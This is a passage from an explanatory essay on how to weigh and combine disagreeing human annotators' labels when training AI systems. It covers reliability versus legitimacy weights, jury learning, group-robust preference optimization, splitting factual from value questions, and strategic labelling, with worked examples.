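The method fails when members of a group share a mistake, even if the groups are real. If the members of B all learned their doses from the out-of-date leaflet, *NUTMEG* will record the leaflet's wrong figures as the truth for B and give B's members high scores. The model can detect that two groups differ consistently, but it can't determine whether they sincerely disagree or one group is mistaken. Designers who use its group labels have decided that a difference between these groups deserves respect, which is reasonable when the labels concern jokes about religion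 but dangerous when they concern drug doses.

### Asking for reasons

An annotator's reasons can reveal that a label is based on the leaflet. If a member of B explains that the limit is six tablets because the leaflet gives that figure, designers can check the figure against the current reference book.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel et al., 2024) used explanations to separate errors from valid disagreement in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a claim follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither. *NUTMEG* describes the approach as collecting annotators' explanations for their labels and evaluating them to remove errors.

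Suppose the text is "Maria tried to call her brother" and the claim is "Maria didn't reach her brother". One annotator says the claim follows, because people usually say "tried" when someone failed. Another says it doesn't, because Maria may have succeeded. Both explanations fit the labels, so both labels should stay. A third annotator says the claim follows because Maria has no telephone. Nothing in the text supports that, so his label is probably an error, although it matches the first annotator's.

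Explanations can also show that annotators are answering different questions, which repetition can't detect. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) collected explanations from ordinary annotators, rather than linguists, for the labels they chose. They often gave different labels because they were judging the truth of different parts of what a text conveyed. In about 13% of the dataset, people who gave the same label had understood the text differently. Labels varied even on twelve items that had received unanimous labels in an earlier dataset.

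*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) compares the explanations in this dataset with those in *VariErr NLI*. Annotators who gave the same type of reason were highly likely to give the same label, and differences in reasoning were the main source of differences in labels. An explanation therefore usually reveals something about why two people disagree, at least when they disagree about what a text means. This is less certain when they disagree about values, because Ana and Noor could both write "It makes fun of a prayer" and give opposite labels.

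For that reason, designers have to be careful about what they ask the person who evaluates the explanations. If they ask Ana whether Noor's objection is a good reason to reject the joke, she may well say no, and the test will then measure agreement with Ana. They should instead ask her whether Noor has described the joke correctly and whether someone who cared about respect for worship could reach Noor's verdict for that reason. Ana can answer yes to both without changing her own label.

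Suppose an annotator, Noor, objects to a joke because she thinks it mocks a prayer, when it actually quotes a pop song. Designers can point this out and ask her to label the joke again. If she now accepts it, her first label was a mistake. If she still objects, because the song is sung at funerals in her community, the designers have learned a reason for her objection that they couldn't have learned from her label alone.

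People's explanations don't always give the real causes of their choices, since people may choose by instinct and invent a good reason afterward. Ben could write "It's only a joke" under every item, which would fit the label without showing whether he read the joke. A sincere annotator who writes poorly in the language of the task could fail the test. Explanations also take much longer to collect than labels, and designers can't collect them for an old dataset whose annotators have left. It is more realistic to ask for them only on items where repeated labels or group differences suggest a sincere dispute.

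### What the tests can establish

The next table compares the four tests on five kinds of annotator.

| Annotator | Repetition | One answer key | A truth per group | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Fails | Low score | Low score | Usually fails |
| Ben, who always clicks "acceptable" | Passes | Low score, unless many others do the same | Low score, unless his group consists of people like him | May pass with a vague reason |
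| Is honestly torn | May fail | Score may fall | Score may fall | Passes |
| Shares a factual mistake with her group | Passes | Low score if one key fits; otherwise part of a second key | High score | Fails if she states the mistake |
| Noor | Passes | Low score if one key fits; otherwise part of a second key | High score if designers group by religion | Passes if the evaluator needn't share her values |

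Repeating items mainly detects noise, and the two methods based on answer keys can detect organised disagreement. Asking annotators for their reasons is the only test with much chance of telling a shared mistake from a difference in values, because it adds information that the labels don't contain. Designers can use repeats and obvious items to find careless annotators, then look for patterns among the remaining labels and ask for reasons where two groups differ.

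Passing all of these tests doesn't entitle annotators to a say. Suppose some annotators despise Noor's religion and enjoy every joke at its expense. They could answer consistently, agree with one another, form a clear statistical group and describe each joke accurately. The tests would correctly identify their view as sincere. Fans of a comedian who writes such jokes could also pass while having almost nothing at stake.

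The tests can't settle what legitimacy weight a group should get, because that weight depends mostly on facts about people's lives and their place in the population. Whether Noor's two labels match doesn't change how much a joke harms her, what share of the public holds her faith, or whom the company promised to represent.

An annotator who fails a test doesn't lose her claim to a say either. If Noor labels fifty jokes while exhausted and contradicts herself on half the repeats, those labels are poor evidence of what she thinks, and designers are right to leave them out. But she and other believers still have as much at stake in the jokes. The company should ask her again when she is rested or ask another believer, because dropping her labels without replacing them would also reduce her group's share of the vote.

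## Using both weights in one pipeline

Even if Noor and her fellow believers pass every test of sincerity, the designers may still not know how much their objections should count. Designers can settle these two questions in separate stages. They first use reliability weights within each group to estimate that group's verdict, then combine the groups' verdicts using legitimacy weights that they fixed before anyone labelled the item.

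### The two-stage rule

Write Pₖ(y) for the probability that group k's verdict on an item is y, and Lₖ for the group's legitimacy weight. No Lₖ is negative, and together they add up to 1. The support for answer y is then

Support(y) = Σₖ Lₖ × Pₖ(y).

To find Pₖ, designers add up the log-odds weights of the group's own members, as in any weighted vote, except that p is now how often an annotator gives her own group's verdict, not how often she matches the whole pool. Designers can use *NUTMEG* for this stage because it estimates a separate truth for each group. Noor and Ana both have a p of 0.95, so each has a weight of 2.94.

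The legitimacy weight Lₖ belongs to the group, so it stays the same when designers discount a careless member's labels. If Ben, a believer, clicks "acceptable" on everything, his labels stop affecting the estimate of what believers think, but believers keep their full share of the decision.

The rule applies only to questions that call for a decision. For a question about a drug dose, designers should pool all the annotators and use ordinary reliability weights. Otherwise the figures in group B's out-of-date leaflet would get a fifth of the support just because B is a fifth of the population.

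### The joke again

Three members of group B objected to a joke and two members of group A accepted it. A noise model that assumes a single true answer assigned a probability of about 97% to the joke being acceptable. Under the two-stage rule, the two labels from A give odds of 361 to 1 that A's verdict is "acceptable", and the three from B give odds of 6,859 to 1 that B's is "not acceptable". Both groups' verdicts are nearly certain, so the result depends almost entirely on the legitimacy weights.

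| Legitimacy weights | A's weight | B's weight | Support for "acceptable" | Support for "not acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the population | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 20% |
| Equal say for each group | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| Five times the stake per head for B | 0.44 | 0.56 | 44% | 56% |

In the last row, each member of B counts five times, so B's 20% of the population gets a weight of 100 against A's 80, or 56% of the total. B wins only if its members have more than four times as much at stake per person as A's. Nobody can measure stakes precisely enough to tell 3.9 from 4.1, but people can argue about whether the ratio is nearer 2 or 10. Designers can make clear what the dispute is about by publishing this break-even ratio.

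With equal say, the unrounded result is 50.1% against the joke. The margin exists only because three Bs and two As happened to see the joke, so it shouldn't decide the outcome, and designers need a rule for ties.

The same five labels can produce a win for A, a tie or a win for B, depending on the weights. If the designers chose the weights after seeing the labels, they could pick whichever result they liked. They can use different weights for jokes about religion and jokes about politics, but they should fix both sets of weights in advance.

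With population weights, group B is still outvoted on every joke where the groups disagree. But its members can read and challenge the weighting rule, and the dataset records that B objected. If a court or a later team decides that believers deserve more weight, the company can recalculate the result without collecting new labels.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system in which the person running a classifier sets the legitimacy weights by hand. That person specifies who should fill the twelve seats of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system picks random annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median jury's verdict, along with how often other juries reached a different one.

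For the joke, group B would get two or three of the twelve seats under population weights, six under equal say, and about seven with a fivefold stake.

The system learned from 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. Most of the 17,280 annotators had rated only about 20 comments. To predict how they would rate other comments, Gordon and colleagues combined a language model, which processes the comment's text, with a recommender system, the kind of program that predicts which films a viewer will like. The recommender system learns from an annotator's own ratings and those of people who resemble her.

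The operator can also make the seats depend on the comment. In one of the researchers' scenarios, a news-sharing site reserves four seats for the group an article concerns. This is a simple version of a stakes weight that varies by item. Another feature finds the smallest change in the jury that would reverse its verdict. The break-even figure of four is the equivalent measure for stakes.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of the resulting juries. Compared with the dataset's annotators, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. The second figure is high partly because one seat, the smallest possible share above zero, is 8.3% of a jury.

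The moderators' juries changed 14% of the classifications. The researchers attribute this to the more diverse juries, but they compared the results with a standard classifier, not with their own system running on the dataset's original mix of annotators. Some of the changes may therefore come from the new prediction method.

Jury learning makes the legitimacy weights visible but has no reliability weights. If Ben rates every comment 0, the system learns to predict 0s for him, and he can still serve on a jury. Taking the median of many juries protects the verdict from a few odd jurors, but not from a group with many careless members. Designers would need to screen annotators for carelessness before adding them to the pool.

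Letting an operator allocate the seats also doesn't make the allocation legitimate. Coyne classes jury learning under authority because it concerns who should decide. But his conditions for authority include random or representative selection, and an operator may choose jurors simply because she agrees with them. The moderators in the experiment had no mandate from anyone. In the news-site scenario, the owner brings in community members to agree on the seats, which is a much better basis for allocating them.

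### Favouring the worst-served group

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, let an algorithm set the weights according to a principle that the designers choose. Ordinary DPO lowers the average loss over all preference pairs, so a large group dominates. The group-robust version tries to make the loss of the worst-served group as small as possible. (Its abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for an unrelated and better-known training method, group relative policy optimization.)

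Each group starts with a weight. At every step, the algorithm draws a preference pair, measures how badly the model fits it, and raises the weight of the pair's group, with a larger increase for a worse fit. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and updates the model, giving more influence to groups with higher weights. A correction for group size compensates for the algorithm drawing a small group's pairs less often.

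Suppose the assistant has to treat everyone alike and currently gives group A's choice a probability of 80% on the divisive pairs. Each group's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that group's choice, which is 0.22 for A and 1.61 for B. If the groups start with equal weights and the step size is 0.01, B's weight rises to about 80% after 100 steps at these losses. The model then moves towards B's choice, B's loss falls, and the process settles where the losses are equal, which on these pairs is at a probability of 50%. In this simple case, favouring the worst-served group gives each group an equal say, however small B is.

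Ramesh and colleagues avoid much of this conflict by naming the group in the prompt, so the model can learn a different answer for each group. That works when people want advice suited to themselves, but it doesn't settle what an assistant should do when it doesn't know who is asking, or when Noor objects to what it tells other people.

The researchers tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. The group-robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country than the ordinary method, and the gaps between countries shrank. Two countries gained weight during training, the same two that the model had been worst at predicting beforehand. The researchers warn that concentrating on the worst case can lower average performance, and they offer a setting that balances the two. They expect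 little benefit when groups are equally large and equally easy to learn.

This method has the opposite weakness to Dawid and Skene's, because carelessness can increase a group's weight. A group that clicks at random has a loss of at least 0.69, whatever the model learns. A careful group with a 5% slip rate can reach about 0.20. Once the model fits both as well as it can, 1,000 more steps at a step size of 0.01 multiply the random group's weight by about 140 relative to the careful one's. Designers therefore have to remove noise inside each group before they use the loss to decide which group needs help.

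### Successors since 2025

The jury learning and group-robust optimization experiments used language models that are small by today's standards. Researchers have since focused on the guarantees of rules for combining preferences.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) combines the preferences of groups in proportion to their size, much like the second stage with population weights. Its main condition requires the system to give each group's favourite answer with a probability of at least α times the group's share of the population. If α is 1 and every group has a different favourite, the probabilities equal the shares. An assistant would then tell the joke in 80% of the relevant conversations and decline in 20%.

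Proportional answers work well for dinner recipes, where variety harms nobody. They help Noor much less, because she objects to the assistant spreading the joke at all, and if ten people ask, it will almost certainly tell the joke at least once.

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) also mixes answers, but only when no option beats every rival. In its example with three equally represented groups, each option gets a probability of one third, because picking one would arbitrarily favour one group. An option that does beat every rival gets a probability of one. With an 80/20 split over two options, the minority's choice therefore never appears. Proportional alignment would give that choice a probability of 20%, so choosing between the two methods is itself a decision about legitimacy.

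Like jury learning, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) predicts individuals' preferences. It draws on low-rank reward modelling, a 2025 method that learns a few basic patterns of preference and describes each annotator as a mixture of them. A voting rule can then combine the predicted rankings, and designers don't have to decide beforehand which groups people belong to.

A trained reward model may not follow even a carefully chosen rule. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Such a model can't produce every ranking. If the only feature is length, for example, it can rank the shortest answer first or the longest, but never the medium one, even if every annotator prefers it. The paper proposes letting the scores of individual answers depart from the sum by as little as possible. Real reward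 models use far more features, so the problem should usually be milder.

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that a reward model can have the desired properties even if the assistant trained on it doesn't. A company that promises believers 20% of the influence should therefore check the finished assistant's behavior on divisive prompts as well as the labels.

### Splitting the question

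Designers can sometimes avoid combining verdicts by asking different people different questions. *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (Hammond and Adelman, 1976) describes a well-known example, a dispute over police ammunition in Denver in the 1970s. The police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they believed would stop suspects more effectively. Critics objected that the bullets caused worse injuries. Each side argued for or against a particular bullet, so claims about ballistics were mixed with views about policing.

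Hammond and Adelman separated the two. Policymakers and citizens said how much importance they gave to stopping a suspect, limiting injury and protecting bystanders. Technical experts, who had no special say over those priorities, judged how each of many bullets would perform on the three measures. The researchers then calculated

overall score = Σ (importance of an aim × the bullet's score on that aim).

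The experts rated the resulting bullet as better at stopping people and less injurious than the one the police already used, and the city adopted it. Splitting the question helped people find this bullet, but a bullet that is better on both counts is preferable under almost any priorities. The case was therefore an easier test of the method than one in which every improvement in one aim made another worse.

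The same calculation works for an assistant. Suppose a user asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller, and the assistant can either state it or refer them to a pharmacist. Ana and other experts score each option out of 100. The figures here are invented.

| Option | Usefulness | Safety | Score if usefulness counts for 60% | Score if usefulness counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the dose | 80 | 60 | 72 | 66 |
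| Refer to a pharmacist | 20 | 90 | 48 | 69 |

Stating the dose wins whenever usefulness counts for more than a third. Ana's expertise determines the scores, but it gives her no extra influence over the percentages. A group that wants more caution can argue for a higher weight on safety without claiming that she got the pharmacology wrong.

Coyne recommends something similar for RLHF as a whole. Designers should divide annotation into separate dimensions and give each its own pipeline, with its own annotators, instructions and checks. Even "helpful" is too broad for one pipeline, because it covers correctness, coherence, complexity and length. Experts could judge whether an answer is correct, while the company could decide how long it should be according to its own taste.

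Coyne also argues that no rule for combining labels can solve the problem alone, since mistakes often begin in recruitment and instructions. This applies to the two-stage rule too. If the instructions ask whether a joke "fits company policy", Noor's answer is her guess about the company, and giving her group more weight only amplifies that guess. Separate pipelines let designers ask her what she thinks the assistant should do instead.

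The pipelines still have to produce one assistant. If an answer does well on correctness but badly on offensiveness to believers, somebody must decide how to trade off the two scores. Coyne replies that any single reward signal already contains such weights, and that designers can ask whether the company, experts or a representative body should set them. This reduces thousands of separate verdicts to a few trade-offs that people can debate in public, though it doesn't remove the problem. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variant of this idea, a representative body chooses the principles and a language model applies them to individual answers.

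### When facts and values don't separate

Splitting depends on finding a factual question that experts can answer without making the public's choice for them. An expert asked whether a bullet is "dangerous" must decide how much evidence is enough. If wrongly calling it safe could lead to deaths, she should perhaps require less evidence before calling it dangerous, but that is a judgment about how bad each mistake would be.

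Designers can reduce the difficulty by asking annotators for estimates instead of verdicts. Ana can give the probability that a dose damages the liver, and a representative body can decide what probability is too high. Choosing what to measure still involves some value judgments. If the safety score counts liver damage but leaves out the pain of people the assistant turned away, estimating probabilities won't correct that omission.

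Words about harm often describe and condemn at once. "Does the joke mock the prayer?" sounds like a factual question, but annotators who find the joke affectionate may not call it mocking. More specific questions help, such as whether the punchline quotes the prayer and whether believers would recognise it. If annotators agree on those answers but still disagree about "mock", designers should handle the remaining disagreement at the legitimacy stage.

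People may also disagree about whether a question is factual. Sending it to experts excludes everyone else, so a company could call a question factual to keep unwelcome opinions out. A reasonable test is whether the experts can name something, such as a measurement or a reference work, that would show them to be wrong. People with ethics degrees could not name anything like that for their judgment of the joke.

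### Who draws the groups

The two-stage rule also gives power to whoever defines the groups. Under equal say, A and B each have half the weight. If someone splits A into people over and under 40, the two new groups together have two thirds of the weight, even though no annotator's opinion has changed.

Population weights don't have this flaw, but they can turn a minority view into the majority result. Imagine 100 annotators in five groups of 20, of whom 60 accept a joke and 40 reject it. If three of the groups each contain 11 people who reject the joke, those three groups have majorities against it. The rule then records 60% support for rejecting the joke, even though 60 of the 100 annotators accept it. Politicians exploit the same effect when they gerrymander electoral districts.

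Designers can fix this by passing on each group's share of support instead of a single verdict. The total is then 40% for rejecting the joke, however they draw the group boundaries. With population weights, the rule becomes an ordinary weighted survey, and the groups only correct for a pool that doesn't match the population. Boundaries still matter when designers give groups extra weight for having more at stake, so they should base those boundaries on who the decision affects and give their reasons before labelling starts.

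Shares also record dissent within a group. If 70% of A and 40% of B would accept a joke, and the population weights are 0.8 and 0.2, single verdicts give the joke 80% support, while shares give 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40%, or 64%. Ramesh and colleagues lost this information by treating each country's most popular survey answer as its preference, however narrow the plurality, though the survey had recorded the exact split.

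Such dissent is common. Gordon and colleagues compared three ways of predicting a person's toxicity rating on a scale from 0 to 4. The average error was 0.90 when the system used no information about the rater, 0.81 when it used the rater's groups, and 0.61 when it also used the rater's individual identity. Group information accounted for less than a third of the improvement. Some of the rest may reflect careless habits, since careless raters like Ben are easy to predict, but it would be surprising if all of it did.

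A believer who enjoys a joke that other believers dislike shouldn't get a lower reliability weight for it, because that would treat sincere disagreement within the group as error. When a group is sincerely divided, designers should base reliability weights on whether annotators answer repeated questions consistently and get obvious items right, not on how often they agree with the group. They should then correct the estimated share of the group holding each view for accidental errors.

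### Small groups and the cost of labels

The rule needs a verdict from every group on every divisive item. In a pool of 120 As and 30 Bs, sending each joke to five random annotators leaves 32% of the jokes without a label from B. If the designers instead ask three people from each group about each of 500 jokes, each A labels 12 or 13 jokes and each B labels 50. The Bs, whom the jokes insult, would then have to read about four times as many of them as the As.

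The designers can collect fewer labels by first asking one annotator from each group and stopping if the two agree. If the two disagree, the designers ask two more from each group. With 30% divisive jokes and a 5% slip rate, this averages about 3.4 labels per joke instead of the original five. It wrongly stops early on about one divisive joke in ten, when one of the first two annotators slips.

For very small groups, even this may be impossible. Only 54 of the 11,262 annotators in Gordon and colleagues' test data were conservative Hispanic men. Their system can borrow information from similar people, which helps until it borrows so much that the group's distinct opinions disappear. When a group has too few annotators, the system will not assemble a jury and prompts the operator to collect more data, which is better than presenting other people's views as the group's own.

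Separate pipelines also require more resources, because each needs its own recruits, checks and computing time. Coyne acknowledges this and notes that training after the initial stage already takes a growing share of computing power. Designers can save the most by limiting the full procedure to topics on which the groups have been shown to differ.

### Strategic labelling

Annotators who know the rule may try to exploit it, but fixed legitimacy weights limit what they can gain. If group B's weight is 0.20, its members can add at most 0.20 to their side's support, however strongly they object.

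Averaged ratings are easier to manipulate than yes-or-no votes, where jurors gain nothing by exaggerating. Suppose a jury of twelve calls a comment toxic if the mean rating exceeds 1. Eight jurors rate it 0 and the other four sincerely think it deserves a 2, so the mean is 0.67. If those four give it a 4 instead, the mean rises to 1.33 and the jury calls the comment toxic. Group-robust optimization also gives more weight to groups the model fits badly, so a group's members could gain influence by giving more extreme or erratic labels.

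*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes a limit on what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. In the limit's strictest form, the group can't obtain more than its true share of the population would allow. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* cites a proof that a related method is approximately immune to strategic voting, but warns that the guarantee depends on the mathematical penalty the designers choose.

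These guarantees concern what annotators say they prefer, but annotators can also lie about who they are. If 31 members of A claim to be believers, they outnumber the 30 real ones, and a fivefold stakes weight then works against the people it should protect. Annotators who learn that a stakes ratio of four decides the result also have a reason to overstate their hurt. Designers should estimate stakes from evidence outside the labelling task, and recruit small groups through organisations that know their members.

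Most annotators in existing datasets had no reason to game the group weights, since nobody had told them about the weights. Publishing the weights tempts annotators to game them, but keeping them secret stops people from challenging them. A company could give the weights to an outside auditor before labelling begins and publish them when it ends. Annotators then couldn't tailor their answers to the weights, and the company couldn't change the weights after seeing the votes.
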